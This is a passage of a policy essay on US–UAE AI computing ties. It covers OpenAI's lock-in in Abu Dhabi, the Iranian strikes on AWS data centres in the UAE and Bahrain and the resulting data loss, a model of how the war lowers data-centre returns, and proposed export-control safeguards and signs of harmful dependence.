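Soliman also speaks of "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf. OpenAI is the clearest example. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services in early November 2026, while Gulf funds were still discussing whether to join its financing round. The same small circle of people in Abu Dhabi may therefore be OpenAI's customers, landlords and investors, and if they disliked an American policy, they could raise it with OpenAI in any of those roles.

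A country gains leverage as it hosts more AI computing. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper on where countries should build data centres, point out that a government can tax, inspect and regulate a company that has invested in its territory, and can require it to work with local partners. They compare large hosts with the oil exporters of OPEC, and think that even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing would give a host leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that capacity offline.

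By that measure the UAE is a long way off. The paper cites a forecast that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would be 0.2 per cent of that. All five gigawatts would be about 5 per cent, which is within the range the authors worry about, but the UAE is unlikely to build that much by 2030.

American companies are not locked in yet. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, found that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus more than a year after officials announced it as the first tenant. OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of the capacity. It can still walk away, and the Emirati side would lose more if it did, since G42 is putting up the buildings. OpenAI will have more to lose once it has signed, moved its work in and turned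 down capacity elsewhere.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

American companies also have to consider Iran. Early on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking the country, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE. Another drone struck close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, according to the Amazon status page quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). The strikes started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage.

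*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that people in the region lost banking, payment, ride-hailing, food delivery and business services. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, also reported the banking and payment failures. Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. That article covered the second disruption of Amazon's Bahrain operations, which drones caused later that month.

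Amazon divides each region into availability zones (AZs), each made up of one or more data centres. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can normally survive the loss of one. Iran's attacks damaged one zone in Bahrain in March, and a disruption to another in April took the whole region offline. The attacks affected all three zones in the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

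On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to anything customers had stored only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes this as permanent data loss in both countries. Amazon was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones and replace damaged equipment. It promised an update on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027, but did not say when either would reopen.

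Most customers had moved by then, because Amazon had urged them to after the first strikes. The Emirati government normally makes domestic companies keep their data in the country, but it let some of them send it abroad. That was sensible, although the rules meant to protect Emirati control of data had left some of it where it was most at risk.

In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, according to Just Security. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that Iran used cruise missiles and that its state media called the site "destroyed". Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been offline since April, so the strike probably interrupted few services, but it probably delayed repairs.

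Iran's Revolutionary Guards have also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus, naming Stargate UAE as a possible target in an April video, according to The National. Reuters reported a cost of $30 billion for Stargate's first gigawatt, while The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. On those figures, the first 200 megawatts would put between $6 billion and $10 billion of equipment within about 200 miles of Iran.

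An attack on Stargate would also be harder to recover from. Amazon's customers mostly needed ordinary servers, which the company had in other countries. A company that lost 35,000 of the newest Nvidia chips would be looking for replacements during a shortage. If it had saved copies of a model it was training, it could resume the training elsewhere, but only after finding available chips.

### What the war does to returns

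Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy tried to measure the danger in money. Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) published in June, estimates the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over 12 years in ten countries. The estimate includes building costs, chips, electricity, taxes, expected revenue and the time from project approval to the first running chips. Two of the three also wrote the Just Security article that summarises the result.

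Before the war, the UAE offered about 3.5 per cent more value than the United States, mainly because it was slightly faster, at 22 months against 24. Delay is expensive because chips lose value quickly and a full data centre of this size brings in nearly $200 million a month at first. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

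The researchers then added the war in two versions.

| | Before the war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in costs other than computing equipment | None | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| War insurance, each year | None | 0.5 per cent of capital costs | 1 per cent of capital costs |
| UAE value compared with the United States | 3.5 per cent higher | 1.7 per cent lower | 7.8 per cent lower |

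Even the short war would put the UAE behind the United States, and the long one would drop it to sixth of the ten countries. The researchers warn that good data on the war's effects is scarce and that the trends matter more than any single figure.

Their insurance assumption looks low. They cite an estimate that Gulf war insurance rose to $5 million for $100 million of cover after the fighting began. At that 5 per cent rate, 0.5 per cent of a site's capital cost would insure a tenth of the site. Insurers were probably charging the most in the first weeks of the war, and the price may have fallen since. But an investor who had to insure the whole site at anything near that rate would get a much worse result than the model gives for a short war.

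The delay assumption may be too high for the first phase at Abu Dhabi, which was well under way when the war began. If Khazna hands over the first 200 megawatts this month, that phase will have taken 19 months from the announcement of the campus, less than the model's pre-war average. Equipment for later phases will have to come through disrupted ports, and their builders will have to compete for engineers who can work somewhere safer. If officials put those phases underground, they will also cost more.

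The effect on investors can also be exaggerated. In the same model, a 5 per cent rise in steady revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a data centre's value. If smaller changes are proportional, Emirati customers could offset the short war's effect on value by paying about 1 per cent more, and the long war's by paying just under 5 per cent more. The state controls many of the likely customers, including Adnoc, so it could afford this if it chose to.

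The UAE cannot easily offset the chance of losing a site altogether. The model treats war mostly as an annual cost to the investor, but a strike that closed a full 100-megawatt site for six months would cost the owner about $1.2 billion in sales. Amazon's sites have been down for nine months.

### Shield or target

Some people thought the Gulf states had another reason to invite American companies. With enough American property on their soil, they might expect the United States to defend them long after it stopped needing their oil. Just Security found that the war did not work out that way. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh had to deal with the consequences of a war that Washington had begun, and American data centres were among Iran's first targets.

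Iran's explanation supports the view that an American operator attracts attack. The Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Amazon site in Bahrain because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", EnterpriseAM reports. The claim may be false, and Iran had reason to make a strike on a commercial building sound military. But the American armed forces use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and they have not said whether the strikes affected them. An Iranian planner could not tell from outside which Amazon building served a ministry and which served a private company. The Abu Dhabi campus, beside an air base with American troops, will have the same problem on a larger scale.

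The opposing argument is that a country will hesitate to destroy billions of dollars' worth of American property because the United States would retaliate. The prospect of retaliation could not deter Iran in March, when the United States was already bombing it and had little left to threaten. But the presence of OpenAI's engineers might well deter a militia whose quarrel was with the UAE alone. Nobody is known to have hit Stargate, but this is weak evidence either way, since a half-built site with few chips is not a very tempting target. A better test would be whether Iran spared data centres run by Emirati companies while it attacked American ones nearby.

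On the evidence so far, American operators attract attacks from countries already at war with the United States, and Iran is the most likely attacker. The condition that Americans run the servers is still worth having because it is the best protection against misuse, but it should come with copies of the data in another country. Emirati officials have also discussed placing drone defences beside the computing centres. If American companies had enough at stake, they would surely ask Washington to supply the interceptors.

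The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that whether a site's exposure to attack should affect access to chips is "a valid point of argument and debate". BIS did not mention this exposure in its July rule. A simple condition would be to allow large shipments only if there is a plan for moving the site's work elsewhere, rehearsed once a year.

### Signs that dependence is doing harm

The United States and the UAE can both benefit from depending on each other, and the UAE would gain little from refusing American technology just because Washington could withdraw it. The question is whether either can still refuse the other something important.

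A rehearsal would be the best way to check how much the Gulf depends on American suppliers. Adnoc could spend a week each year planning production without OpenAI's models and record how much longer the work took. If it took a few extra days, the dependence would be tolerable. If the rehearsal went worse each year, or managers started cancelling it because they could not spare the time, Adnoc would have lost the ability to plan without the models, without having decided to give it up. A hospital or bank could run the same test on its cloud accounts.

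The terms of renewal would be another sign. American officials can reasonably ask G42 for better customer checks before its approval expires in April 2027. If they asked instead for a cut in oil prices or a vote at the United Nations, they would be using the chips to direct Emirati policy on matters unrelated to computing. Very short renewals would also be a sign, because a company that must ask again every few months can rarely refuse American demands. A growing delay between a model's release to American customers and its release to Emirati ones would be another.

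The warning signs for the United States would probably appear first inside companies. OpenAI and Oracle will know how much of their computing is in Abu Dhabi and how many weeks they would need to replace it. Once either company could no longer replace it without cutting off customers, an Emirati threat to the power supply or an Iranian missile would be a serious danger. American officials could require the companies to report the replacement time privately, which would take little effort.

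BIS should also watch how it responds to violations itself. Suppose its officer in the UAE found that a G42 customer was a front for a Chinese developer. A healthy response would be a penalty, or at least a letter holding up the next shipment. If American companies with leases, customers and investors in Abu Dhabi persuaded the government to let the matter pass, the chips would no longer be giving Washington any leverage over G42. The public might not hear of the violation, but companies have to disclose their federal lobbying, and a sudden increase in filings about Emirati export status would give reporters a reason to investigate.
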